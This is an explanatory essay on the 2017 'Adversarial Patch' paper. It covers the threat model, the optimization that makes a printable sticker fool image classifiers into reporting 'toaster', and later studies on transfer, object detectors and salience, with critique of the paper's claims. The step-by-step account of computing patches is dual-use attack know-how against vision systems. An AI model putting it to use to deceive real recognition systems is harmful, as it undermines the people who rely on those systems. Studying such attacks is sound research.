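# The 2017 "Adversarial Patch" paper by Brown, Mané, Roy, Abadi and Gilmer

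## What the paper asked and what attacker it assumed

In December 2017 five researchers at Google, Tom Brown, Dandelion Mané, Aurko Roy, Martín Abadi and Justin Gilmer, released *Adversarial Patch*, a short paper on a weakness in image-recognition software. It describes a picture that anyone can print, cut out and leave in view of a camera, and that makes the software report an object the attacker has chosen, which in the paper's examples is a toaster.

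The opening illustration in "Adversarial Patch" consists of two photographs of a tabletop. The first shows a banana and a notebook, and VGG16, a neural network that labels photographs, labels it "banana" with 97% confidence. The second was taken after a printed sticker was placed on the table beside the banana, and VGG16 labels it "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Two photographs aren't enough to measure how often the trick works. Brown and his colleagues also computed the sticker using VGG16 itself and four other networks, so they were attacking a network whose inner workings they could inspect. Someone else's system might be harder to fool.

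### Classifiers and adversarial examples

VGG16 is an image classifier, a neural network that gives a whole picture one label, even if the picture shows a banana, a notebook and an odd sticker. It assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list and returns the label with the highest probability. The "confidence" in the banana demonstration is that probability. VGG16 was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, including "banana" and "toaster".

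An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network mislabel a picture by changing it in a way that people could hardly see. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error, and the same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures.

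Most of the work that followed kept to small changes and put a number on "small". Write the original picture as a long list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the altered picture as x̂. The usual rule is

‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε,

which means that no single number may move by more than ε. Within that limit the attacker may alter every pixel. An attacker who wants a particular label ŷ looks for the x̂ that makes log P(ŷ | x̂), the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to ŷ, as large as possible. In one demonstration Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a classifier's answer with ε at 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

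Goodfellow and his co-authors explained why tiny changes to an image's pixels can have a large effect on a network's output. Suppose part of the network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average magnitude m. If the attacker changes every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by εmn. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so even a tiny ε changes the total by a large amount. But the argument depends on the attacker changing all the inputs, which is easy only for someone who can edit the image file.

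This view of the problem is still current. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the example of a panda photograph that looks unchanged to a person but gets the wrong label. Brown and colleagues began with the same idea, describing adversarial examples in their first sentence as inputs that change a network's output "without a visible change to a human". Their own sticker is visible, so it counts as an adversarial example only under a wider definition, such as the one Gilmer, Adams and colleagues adopted seven months later in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake.

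### The attacks that came before

By late 2017, several groups had already tested physical adversarial examples with a camera. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed slightly altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the photographs through a classifier. When their simplest method changed each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the classifier labelled about 36% of the photographed pictures correctly, compared with about 80% of unaltered pictures printed and photographed the same way.

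Pictures altered to produce a particular wrong label were much more fragile. Under the same limit, the classifier got only 1% of them right before printing, but 60% after they were printed and photographed. Each picture also needed its own computation. Brown and colleagues summarised this work as showing that printed examples survive "even under different lighting and orientations", which slightly overstates the result, because Kurakin and colleagues worked in normal indoor light and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page.

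Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made objects that fool a classifier from many viewing angles. They computed a surface pattern for a 3D-printed turtle, and a classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. It labeled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimizes the average result over many random changes of view, and Brown and colleagues adopted it. The method is designed to keep the turtle looking close to an ordinary one. The pattern suits only that turtle, so an attacker would have to replace the object in the scene with an altered copy.

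Two other groups made strong changes confined to a small area. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, presented in October 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed coloured eyeglass frames for about 22 cents a pair and wore them to fool face-recognition networks. The networks misidentified one researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of his photographs, and another as the actor Clive Owen in only 16%. The researchers computed each pair for one wearer, using photographs of that person, and tested the frames at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows.

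Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their road-sign classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. They also made an ImageNet classifier label a microwave as a phone, using a single sticker that resembles the toaster patch. But they computed their stickers for a given object and kept them on its surface, so they had to compute new stickers for each new object.

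These physical attacks depended on the scene, but Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, had computed a single faint pattern that misleads a classifier when added to almost any photograph. Using 10,000 pictures, they made a pattern for VGG16 that changed the label of 78% of held-out pictures. However, the pattern covers every pixel, which makes it awkward to use against a camera pointed at a room. Their measurements come from stored images, though they did offer a smartphone video. The attacker also can't choose the wrong label, which tends to be one of a few "dominant" labels that the search happens to favour.

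Brown and colleagues wanted a single object that was small enough to print, still worked when photographed, could be used in scenes its maker had never seen, and made a classifier output a label chosen in advance. They could aim for all of this because they dropped the requirement that people not notice the attack, which most of their predecessors had tried to keep, at least in spirit.

### What the attacker can do, knows and wants

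A threat model states what an attacker can do, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. *Adversarial Patch* assumes an attacker who can replace one region of the picture with anything. No ε limits how much a pixel inside the region can change, so it can go from black to white. The attacker changes nothing outside the region. Such an attacker could leave a sticker on a table but could not repaint the room or tamper with the camera. The sticker is meant to work anywhere in the field of view, so it does not have to touch the object that the classifier would otherwise report.

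Brown and colleagues wrote that the attacker doesn't need to know the lighting, the camera angle, the other items in the scene or the type of classifier. To make the patch work without knowledge of the scene, they trained it on many different pictures, placing it at random positions, sizes and rotations. They knew the patch had limits, and the instructions beside their printable sticker advise keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

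An attacker needs a network to compute the patch, but it need not be the one under attack. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Someone who computes a patch on freely available networks and then holds it up to a stranger's camera is making a black-box attack. The attack relies on transfer, meaning that the patch also works on a model that wasn't used to make it. Brown et al. tested transfer in separate experiments, not in the tabletop demonstration.

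The attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose. If the attacker wants "toaster" and the classifier calls a banana a slug, the attack has failed. Because the attacker needs a specific label and must use the same patch on every picture, the task is much harder and the patch much bigger. For comparison, the paper cites work in which changing one pixel in a 32-by-32 picture was enough to mislead a network on most images. That attacker knew the network, computed the change separately for each picture and accepted any wrong label.

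The computation doesn't depend on where the sticker will be placed, so its maker can finish the work in advance. Brown and colleagues considered this the significant part. The finished patch is an ordinary image file that the maker can post online for others to download and print. Only the maker needs access to some networks and the skill to run an optimization, since anyone with a printer can use the result. With Sharif's glasses, by contrast, a second attacker would have had to supply photographs of their own face and run the computation again.

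### Why the authors gave up invisibility

"Adversarial Patch" argues briefly that an attack can be conspicuous and still work. Many machine-learning systems run without a person checking every input, so nobody may notice the sticker. A person who does see it may not understand its purpose and may "instead view it as a form of art". The paper adds that attackers have even more reason to prefer large, noticeable changes when a model's designers have hardened it against small ones.

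Sharif and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite a year earlier. They held that an unnoticed attack is especially harmful because it survives at least a casual inspection. They also held that it gives the attacker an excuse, since someone wearing odd glasses can blame the machine for failing to recognise them. Eykholt and colleagues took a middle course by shaping their stickers to look like graffiti, reasoning that people see vandalised signs all the time and ignore them.

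To my mind's eye these positions differ less about networks than about who is standing nearby.

A guard at a door may well stop someone with a garish sticker on their forehead, but nobody is watching when a program sorts uploaded photographs overnight. Brown and colleagues did not study human observers, so their suggestion that people might mistake a patch for art is a guess, though a reasonable one. They did not rely on it entirely, and also made disguised patches, including one with a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign.

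### The workshop text and the later preprint

The paper exists in two versions from the same month. Brown and his colleagues prepared the earlier one for *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, a workshop on 8 December 2017 at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. They posted the later one to the preprint server arXiv on 27 December. The abstract and the banana demonstration are the same in both, but they changed how they justified the attack and how much they claimed for it.

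In the workshop text, Brown and colleagues gave the example of an airport surveillance system that recognises weapons, laptops and other objects as they pass. A patch on such an object "may perhaps fool the system", they wrote, even though any person could see the patch. This example fits poorly with another passage in the same text, where they expected a model that labels several objects in one picture to report the patch as a toaster and label the rest of the picture as usual, so such a system might report both a toaster and a gun. The preprint has the more general point about unchecked inputs instead of the airport example.

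The authors weakened their claim about defences between the workshop text and the preprint. They first called existing defences against small perturbations "unlikely to work" on a patch, then wrote that these defences "may not be robust" to one. The softer wording suits the evidence better, because they tested no defended classifier in either version. They relied on other people's results with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where hardened models had failed against changes larger than those they had trained on. Both versions still conclude that defending only against small perturbations is "insufficient".

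The later version also drops the workshop text's acknowledgment that the patch "sometimes resembles the target class". If the patch looks something like a toaster, it is less puzzling that a classifier labels it a toaster.

Most of the other changes are additions. The tie-dye disguise was already in the workshop text, but the preprint adds a formal constraint for disguises, ‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε, which keeps every pixel of the patch p within ε of a chosen starting image p_orig. This applies the old limit on visible change to the sticker alone. The preprint also adds a citation of Moosavi-Dezfooli's work on universal perturbations, a trial on a phone app that the patch was not designed to fool, and a full-page sticker that readers are invited to print and try.

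## How the patch is computed and why it works

Brown and colleagues adjusted the pixels of the patch until the classifier's output was "toaster", without changing the classifier itself. Training normally adjusts the classifier instead, until it labels a set of pictures correctly.

For an ordinary adversarial example, Athalye describes the computation on his website as two steps, repeated many times. Find the small change to the pixels that most increases log P(ŷ | x̂) and make it, then pull any pixel that has moved further than ε back to the limit. The patch needs the same kind of step, which is known as gradient ascent, but only the patch's pixels move, there is no ε, and the picture around the patch keeps changing. One round goes like this:

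1. Take the current patch, which may start as a plain grey disc.
2. Draw a random picture from a training collection, along with a random location, rotation and size.
3. Turn and resize the patch, and paste it over that part of the picture.
4. Run the result through the classifier and read off the probability of "toaster".
5. Work out, for each pixel of the patch, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the logarithm of that probability, and move it slightly in that direction.

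The next round starts from the improved patch with new random draws.

The paper gives few of the settings used to compute the patch. Some plausible ones appear in *craft_attack_patch.py*, a public program for attacking classifiers of skin photographs. Its comments still mention ImageNet models and toasters, which suggests that its writers adapted code for the original patch. The program uses eight pictures per step, makes the patch anywhere from a tenth of the picture's width to the full width, and tilts it by up to 22.5 degrees either way. If Brown and colleagues used a similar range of tilts, that would explain why they advised keeping the printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright.

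### The objective

The paper writes the pasting step as an operator, A(p, x, l, t). It takes a patch p, a picture x, a location l and a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. It applies t to the patch, puts the result into the picture at l, and returns the altered picture. The patch to be found is then

p̂ = arg max_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ].

Here ŷ is the target class, and Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability the classifier assigns to it. X is the set of training images, T is the range of transformations, L is the range of locations, and ∼ means "drawn at random from". E is the average over these draws, and "arg max_p" means the patch p that maximizes this average.

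In the workshop text, Brown and colleagues wrote the pasting step with a mask, a grid that holds 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. Each pixel of the result therefore comes from either the patch or the picture, and the patch can take any shape. This earlier version of the formula averages only over transformations, while the preprint's version also averages over pictures and locations.

Averaging over pictures stops the patch from relying on one background, and averaging over locations, rotations and sizes stops it from relying on one placement. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) first computed a small square of visible noise without this averaging, for one picture and one position. When they shifted the square by a single pixel, the classifier went back to the original label with high confidence, and the square also failed on other pictures. They then drew a new picture and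 position at every step of the computation. Using only pixel values that an image file can store, they made the target label the classifier's first choice in 74.1% of attempts on pictures outside the training set.

However, the patch is optimized only for the changes included in the average. Brown and colleagues list translation, scaling and rotation, but no changes to the patch's brightness or printed colour. The method therefore gives less support to their claim that the attacker need not know the lighting than to their claim about the background.

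### A small example

Suppose that one patch, on three random draws, gets the following probabilities of "toaster" before and after training. The numbers are invented.

| Draw | Before | Log before | After | Log after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the corner of a street scene | 0.02 | −3.912 | 0.60 | −0.511 |
| Tilted, beside a dog | 0.10 | −2.303 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| Large and upright, on a desk | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
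| Mean log | | −2.303 | | −0.280 |

With a perfect patch, the classifier would give the target class a probability of 1 on every draw, so the mean log probability would be 0. The street scene alone accounts for over half of the gap between the starting mean and 0.

Without the logarithm, a patch could score well by succeeding on easy draws, even if it failed on hard ones. For example, a patch that gets 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 has a higher plain average than one that gets 0.60 every time, 0.663 against 0.600, although it fails on one picture in three. Its mean log is much lower, −1.542 against −0.511.

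The logarithm also changes how much each draw influences the next step. A classifier computes a raw score for every label, then converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the target's probability is q, a small increase in its raw score raises q at the rate q(1 − q) and log q at the rate 1 − q. Without the logarithm, the rates for the three starting draws are about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.25, so the street scene would hardly affect the patch. With the logarithm, they are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.50, so the street scene affects it most.

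Brown and colleagues also trained one patch jointly on five ImageNet classifiers, Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They give no separate formula for this, but it amounts to averaging over networks as well as pictures. A pattern that exploits a quirk of VGG16 but does nothing to the other four gets a poor average. The hope is that a pattern that works on all five will also work on a network not used in training.

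### Disguising the patch

Brown and colleagues describe the disguise in two ways that aren't equivalent. In the method section, they cap the change to any one pixel. In the experiments section, they say instead that they minimized the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) to a tie-dye pattern and applied a peace-sign mask during training.

In a patch with only 100 pixel values, changing every value by 0.1 would give an L2 distance of 1, and so would changing only one value by 1. A cap of 0.2 on the change to each value would allow the first change but forbid the second.

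Minimizing a distance while maximizing the chance of "toaster" also requires a decision about how much of one to give up for the other. In *craft_attack_patch.py* this is a weight, α. Written as something to maximize, its objective is

E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))] − (α/2) Σ (p − p_orig)²,

where p_orig is the tie-dye pattern and the sum runs over all the patch's pixel values. A large α keeps the patch close to the tie-dye pattern and leaves less room for whatever fools the classifier. If the original code worked the same way, the disguised patches in the paper came from this penalty, and the cap is a simplified statement of the idea.

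### Is the patch more "salient" than real objects?

Brown and colleagues believe the attack works because of how image classifiers are trained. A photograph can show several things, but only one label counts as correct in training, so a network has to learn to find the most "salient" item. In their view, the patch takes advantage of this by being "much more salient than objects in the real world".

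Part of this follows from the softmax. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the patch can make "banana" less probable without removing any evidence of the banana. If, to use invented numbers again, the raw score for "banana" stays at 12 and the score for "toaster" rises to 17, "toaster" becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as "banana". In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) interpret the attack similarly, as putting a high-confidence "deep net toaster" into the picture that overrides the other labels.

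Karmon and colleagues doubted that the patch stands out to the network. They attacked Inception v3 with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the picture. They took misclassified pictures containing the patch and changed pixels anywhere in them, step by step, until the classifier gave the original label again. Then they mapped where the changes had been largest. They also made maps by changing the picture to lower the classifier's score for the false label.

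Karmon and colleagues concluded that the patch is often not particularly salient, contrary to what Brown and colleagues had suggested. In one case, a patch had caused a sports car to be labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, and the changes made to correct the label altered the car and its surroundings but barely changed the patch. In another, where a killer whale had been labelled "baseball", the changes fell both inside and outside the patch. Across 2,800 patched pictures, the most heavily changed 42-by-42 window overlapped the patch in only 0.13% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the type of patch and the measure.

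The patch was in the bottom right corner. If it sat flush with the edges, a window placed at random would overlap it about 2.7% of the time. Six of the eight percentages are well below that baseline. The other two, 5.2% and 5.4%, are about twice the baseline, and both come from patches with ordinary pixel values.

A gradient map shows where small changes to the image would shift the classifier's answer fastest, but those places may not be what caused the answer. The patch caused the answer "iPod", since the experimenters had changed nothing else, yet strengthening the car may still be the easiest way to return the answer to "sports car".

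Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, got nearly the opposite result with a different kind of map. They used Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the activity in a late layer of the network, weighted by its effect on a chosen label. With ordinary targeted patches covering about 8% of the picture, 76% of the heat for the false label fell on the patch. When they trained patches to avoid the heat as well as fool the classifier, the share dropped to 6.8%, less than an even spread would give, but the classifier still assigned the target class to 78% of pictures.

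Some patches didn't show up on the map even without any such training. In a test of universal patches on another classifier, an ordinary patch for "bus" succeeded on 92.6% of pictures but received 0.0% of the map's heat. A patch's absence from the map is therefore weak evidence against the salience explanation.

LaVAN's patches also differed from the toaster patch. Karmon and colleagues trained them on one network, without rotating or resizing them, and let half of them use pixel values that no real image could contain. Their objective rewarded lowering the original label's score as well as raising the target's, so it directly encouraged patches that weaken the evidence for the real object. The toaster objective encourages this only through the softmax. Their result may therefore hold for their own patches without being strong evidence about the larger printed one.

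Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, examined what a patch does inside a network. ResNet-50 computes features at a grid of positions across the picture and then averages them. Each feature can depend on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than a standard 224-by-224 input, so even a small patch can affect most features, although its influence on each feature fades with distance from the centre of that feature's region. When a patch covered 3% of each picture in a set of 5,000 from ImageNet, the share of positions indicating a wrong label rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the final label was wrong 99.9% of the time.

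Xiang and colleagues also found extremely large values for the false label at some positions, which can easily overwhelm a plain average. Suppose 45 positions each give "banana" 10 and "toaster" 0, while four give "toaster" 200 and "banana" 0. The averages are 9.2 for "banana" and 16.3 for "toaster", although "banana" leads at 45 of the 49 positions. This is a more concrete version of what Brown and colleagues called salience. I find it more convincing than either set of maps, though Xiang and colleagues counted any wrong label and did not study the toaster patch itself.

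### The prediction about object detectors

If the attack depends on each picture getting only one label, it should be much less effective on models that can assign several. Brown and colleagues therefore predicted that an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds, would report a toaster along with everything else in the scene. They expected the same of segmentation models, which assign a label to every pixel, but they didn't test either type of model.

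In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the toaster patch on the detector Faster R-CNN. In their illustration, the detector still recognised all the other objects correctly, as predicted, but this is their only example. The detectors in their experiments used the 20 labels of Pascal VOC, a standard image collection, which don't include "toaster", so such a detector could not have confirmed the other half of the prediction.

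Liu and colleagues then designed a patch for detectors. For each training picture, they set the correct answer to a single box around the patch, with a label they chose, and adjusted the patch to make the detector's output match. This pushes the detector to report the patch and omit everything else. One such patch cut Faster R-CNN's score from 75.10 to 0.98.

That score is mean average precision, or mAP. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps the true box enough. In Lee and Kolter's tests, the overlap had to be at least half of the total area covered by the two boxes. For each label, average precision combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of real objects that the detector finds. The mAP is the average of these values over all labels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

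Lee and Kolter pointed out that DPatch did not keep pixel values within the range an image can hold, so nobody could print or display the patch. They repeated the method with that limit in place on the detector YOLOv3 and compared it with a simpler method of their own. Their method adjusted the patch to maximize the detector's errors on the real objects, without aiming for any particular label, and varied the patch's position, size, brightness and tilt.

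Lee and Kolter's patch reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 40.9 to 7.2, counting only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. DPatch with valid pixel values reduced it only to 26.8, which they call marginally better than a random image. Some of that smaller drop may come from covering objects, because the patch could land anywhere. The further drop to 7.2 reflects what Lee and Kolter trained their patch to do. They also printed their patch and showed it to a live webcam, and YOLOv3 stopped detecting objects elsewhere in the scene, though the patch had less effect on distant ones.

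Lee and Kolter also noticed that the detector often reported DPatch's patch with high confidence "without suppressing other detections". They suspected that the training objective was responsible. YOLOv3 divides the picture into a grid, and the one cell containing the patch dominates DPatch's objective, so once the detector recognises the patch, training does little to suppress other detections.

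A detector's mAP can fall because it misses objects or because it reports objects that aren't there. To account for this, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) ignored false detections at the patch in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They put universal patches in the corner of the picture, away from the objects under attack, and trained each to make YOLOv2 miss one category. The mAP still fell from 76.85 to 56.24.

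The patch affects YOLOv2 because each of the detector's final outputs can draw on the whole picture. When Saha and colleagues narrowed the area that each output could use, the patch did not lower the mAP, which was 59.55 without it and 59.57 with it. But narrowing the area had itself lowered the mAP on clean pictures by about 17 points.

Segmentation models show the same dependence on context. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, altered small regions of street scenes and changed the labels of cars and other objects well outside those regions. Most of the alterations were faint, unlike the toaster patch. Networks that use wide context were much more vulnerable than a simpler one that relies on nearby pixels.

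The prediction that a patch cannot affect what a detector reports elsewhere in the scene therefore holds for the patch that Brown and colleagues made. They trained it to produce the label "toaster", not to hide other objects from a detector, and the little direct evidence is consistent with the prediction. But the prediction is false for patches in general. An attacker who wants a detector to miss a gun, rather than report a toaster beside it, needs to train the patch for that purpose.

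## What the tests measured, on stored images and with a printed sticker

Brown and colleagues digitally pasted the patch into stored ImageNet photographs, hundreds of times at each size, and counted how often a classifier labeled the image "toaster". They also printed the patch and put it in front of a camera, but they reported success rates only for the digital tests.

### The five-model experiment

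Brown and colleagues used the same five classifiers for training and testing: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four conditions:

- White-box on one model: they trained a patch on one classifier and tested it on that classifier.
- White-box ensemble: they trained one patch on all five classifiers and averaged its success over the five.
- Black-box: they trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on the fifth.
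- Control: they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster.

For each patch size, Brown et al. drew a new set of 400 random test pictures and pasted the resized patch at a random position in each.

Because the patch looks a little like a toaster, Brown and colleagues also tested a picture of a real toaster, pasted into the photographs as a control. They call the real toaster's performance "relatively poor" and their own patches "far more effective". They used only one toaster picture, though, and a different one might have done somewhat better.

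Counting only the answer "toaster" as a success also rules out the possibility that the patch works just by covering the object. Covering the banana could make the classifier miss it, but that alone wouldn't make it answer "toaster".

The black-box condition is a milder test than its name suggests. All five classifiers were trained on ImageNet, VGG19 is VGG16 with three extra layers, and Xception is a modified Inception design. Brown and colleagues don't say which classifier they held out, but unless it was ResNet-50, the patch had been trained on a close relative of it.

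### How large the patch has to be

Brown and colleagues published their results as curves, without a table of numbers. Karmon and colleagues estimated from the curves that a white-box patch has to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed in about 90% of tests, and that a disguised patch has to cover about 35%. They gave no estimate for the black-box condition.

With 400 pictures and a success rate of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, so the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. At a success rate of 50%, it would be about 5 points. These margins cover only the random choice of pictures and positions. A second patch, trained from another starting point or for another label, might do noticeably better or worse, and the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

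Many ImageNet classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a square patch covering 10% of the image is about 71 pixels on each side, nearly a third of the image's width. A round patch of the same area is about 80 pixels across. A square disguised patch covering 35% of the image is about 133 pixels on each side.

Brown and colleagues say that the disguised patch can "retain much of its power", which is true if it covers three and a half times the area. They also call the result "an innocuous sticker". The tie-dye peace sign may look innocent, but it fills a third of the frame at that size.

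The curves in "Adversarial Patch" show that success depends on how much of the picture the patch covers. Taken literally, the conclusion's claim that the patch fools classifiers "regardless of the scale or location" contradicts those curves, though it is fair to say that an attacker can use one patch at many sizes without computing it again. The abstract's more modest claim, that the attack works "even when the patches are small", is also hard to reconcile with a patch a third as wide as the picture. "Adversarial Patch" later says that fooling a model reliably takes a "significantly larger" patch than easier attacks need.

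### Other target classes

The abstract also says that the patches can make a classifier "output any target class", but every result in the paper has "toaster" as the target. The method accepts any label, so the claim was plausible, and other researchers have since tried more labels.

Phillip Lippe did so in UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, a University of Amsterdam course exercise. He trained square patches for five labels on ResNet34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures. He varied the patch's position but not its rotation or size, which makes the task easier than the original. The table gives the share of pictures that ResNet34 assigned to the target class.

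| Patch size | Pineapple | School bus | Goldfish | Toaster | Lipstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels (2% of the picture) | 79.74% | 78.79% | 69.53% | 48.89% | 43.36% |
| 48 × 48 pixels (4.6%) | 94.48% | 93.95% | 93.53% | 90.48% | 86.05% |
| 64 × 64 pixels (8.2%) | 98.72% | 98.22% | 98.34% | 98.58% | 96.41% |

These rates are probably too high, because Lippe trained each patch on 4,500 of the 5,000 pictures and then tested it on all 5,000. He reports, though, that in most experiments the patches did just as well on the 500 he had held back.

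The test code has a bigger problem. Lippe meant to try the patch at four random positions in each picture and average the results, but the code as printed never restores the original picture between tries, so the picture carries one patch on the first try and as many as four on the last. If the table came from this code, its results probably overstate how well a single patch would do.

The largest toaster patch averaged 98.58% over four tries. Since no try can exceed 100%, the first try, with a single patch, must have succeeded at least 4 × 98.58 − 300 = 94.3% of the time. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 61.9% for the 48-pixel toaster patch and no useful minimum for the 32-pixel one. So the result for the largest patch holds up, but the results for the smaller ones are better read as upper limits.

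The choice of target matters much more when the patch is small. At 64 pixels, the success rates for the five labels are within 2.3 percentage points, but at 32 pixels the rate for "pineapple" is 36 points higher than for "lipstick". Karmon and colleagues found an even wider spread with their 42-pixel patches. On pictures of bananas, their "baseball" patch succeeded 98% of the time and their "volcano" patch 6%. They tentatively suggest that a label such as "volcano" depends more on the overall structure of the picture, which a small patch can't easily supply.

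The phrase "any target class" therefore looks about right for a large patch on a known network, at least for the labels people have tried, but it's too strong for a small patch.

Lippe's smallest patches also looked most like their targets. The 32-pixel goldfish patch shows a goldfish with an eye and the right colour, while the larger goldfish patch is more abstract. He also noticed that patches worked especially well on pictures that already resembled the target, such as a goldfish patch on a photograph of another fish. An attacker with a particular scene in mind could therefore do better or worse than the average success rate over random pictures.

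### Networks the patch was not trained on

Lippe also tried his 64-pixel pineapple patch on DenseNet121, a network with a different design. It succeeded on 65.28% of pictures, compared with 98.72% on ResNet34. This result covers only one patch and one new network. The test also used the same code, so the true rate for a single patch may be well below 65%. Still, Lippe had trained the patch on only one classifier and done nothing to help it transfer.

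In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test and found much weaker transfer. They used Brown and colleagues' ensemble method to make ten patches, each for a different label, including "banana", "cup" and "electric guitar" but not "toaster". They trained each patch on three classifiers and pasted it into 5,000 test pictures, with random shifts and rotations. They also printed the patches and photographed them on real objects. The table gives the success rates for both tests.

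| Classifier | Used to train the patches? | Stored pictures | Printed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 25.6% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 43.1% | 23.3% |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 61.0% | 34.4% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| MobileNet | No | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Inception v3 | No | 10.6% | 15.6% |
| Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s | No | 0.3–0.5% | 2.2–4.4% |

Size is one of several design differences that could explain why these patches did so much worse on unfamiliar networks than Lippe's did. At 50 by 50 pixels, they cover 5% of the picture, half of what the toaster patch needed for 90% success, and success in Lippe's table changes quickly around that size. But size can't be the whole explanation, because these patches were weak even on the networks that Pintor and colleagues trained them on, while Lippe's slightly smaller 48-pixel toaster patch succeeded on its own network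 at least 62% of the time.

The training pictures may matter more. Pintor and colleagues trained each patch on 20 pictures and went through them 5,000 times, while Lippe used 4,500 pictures and went through them five times. A patch trained on only 20 pictures may come to depend on background details that other pictures lack.

The choice of ensemble could also hurt transfer. AlexNet and SqueezeNet are weaker classifiers, labeling only 56% and 58% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 70% to 74% for the three standard networks outside the ensemble. A pattern that exploits the weaknesses of AlexNet and SqueezeNet may have little effect on a better network, whereas Brown and colleagues trained on four networks that probably had more in common with the fifth. Pintor and colleagues didn't vary these factors one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

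Their patches caused errors in the unfamiliar networks, but often without producing the chosen label. Inception v3 labelled 69.6% of the test pictures correctly without a patch and 41.2% with one. The target class was its top prediction for only 10.6% of patched pictures and among its top five for 31.7%. The patches would be quite useful to someone who only wants the classifier to be wrong, but most of the attempts failed by the standard of "Adversarial Patch", which requires the classifier to output the target class.

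The three adversarially trained networks had been trained on deliberately altered pictures to resist small perturbations. The patches almost never made them output the chosen label but still lowered their accuracy, in one case from 62.5% to 49.5%. This suggests that a patch made on ordinary networks and downloaded from the internet would rarely make an adversarially trained network output a particular label. The results don't refute Brown and colleagues' warning that defences of this kind "may not be robust" to a patch, because Pintor and colleagues didn't compute any patches on the adversarially trained networks.

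Tests of the same ten patches also bear on the claim that location doesn't matter. Each point on Brown and colleagues' curves averages over 400 random positions, which could hide regular failures in one part of the picture. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) placed the ImageNet-Patch patches at every second pixel position, at 50, 25 and 10 pixels a side, in all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, and found stable "hot-spots" of vulnerability on ResNet-50. These patches are smaller than the toaster patch needs to be, and a larger patch's success may depend less on position.

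### The printed sticker

For the physical test, Brown and colleagues printed the patch on an ordinary colour printer and placed it in what they call a variety of real-world situations. Their evidence is the two banana photographs and a video. They don't report how many photographs they took or what share of them fooled the classifier. The 99% in the banana demonstration is VGG16's confidence in its answer for one photograph, not the patch's success rate.

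Brown and his colleagues' only physical test on someone else's system used Demitasse, an iPhone image-recognition app. They found "some transferability", but only when the patch filled a significant fraction of the picture, larger than in the banana photograph. They don't report how large the patch had to be or how many attempts they made.

Brown and colleagues suggest that printing may be the cause. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and Sharif and colleagues had adjusted their eyeglass frames for this, but Brown and colleagues hadn't adjusted their patch. That may be right, but the Demitasse trial introduced both an unfamiliar network and a printed patch, so it can't separate their effects. They could have learned more by photographing the sticker and running the pictures through a network they had held out of training, because they already knew how that network responded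 to pasted patches.

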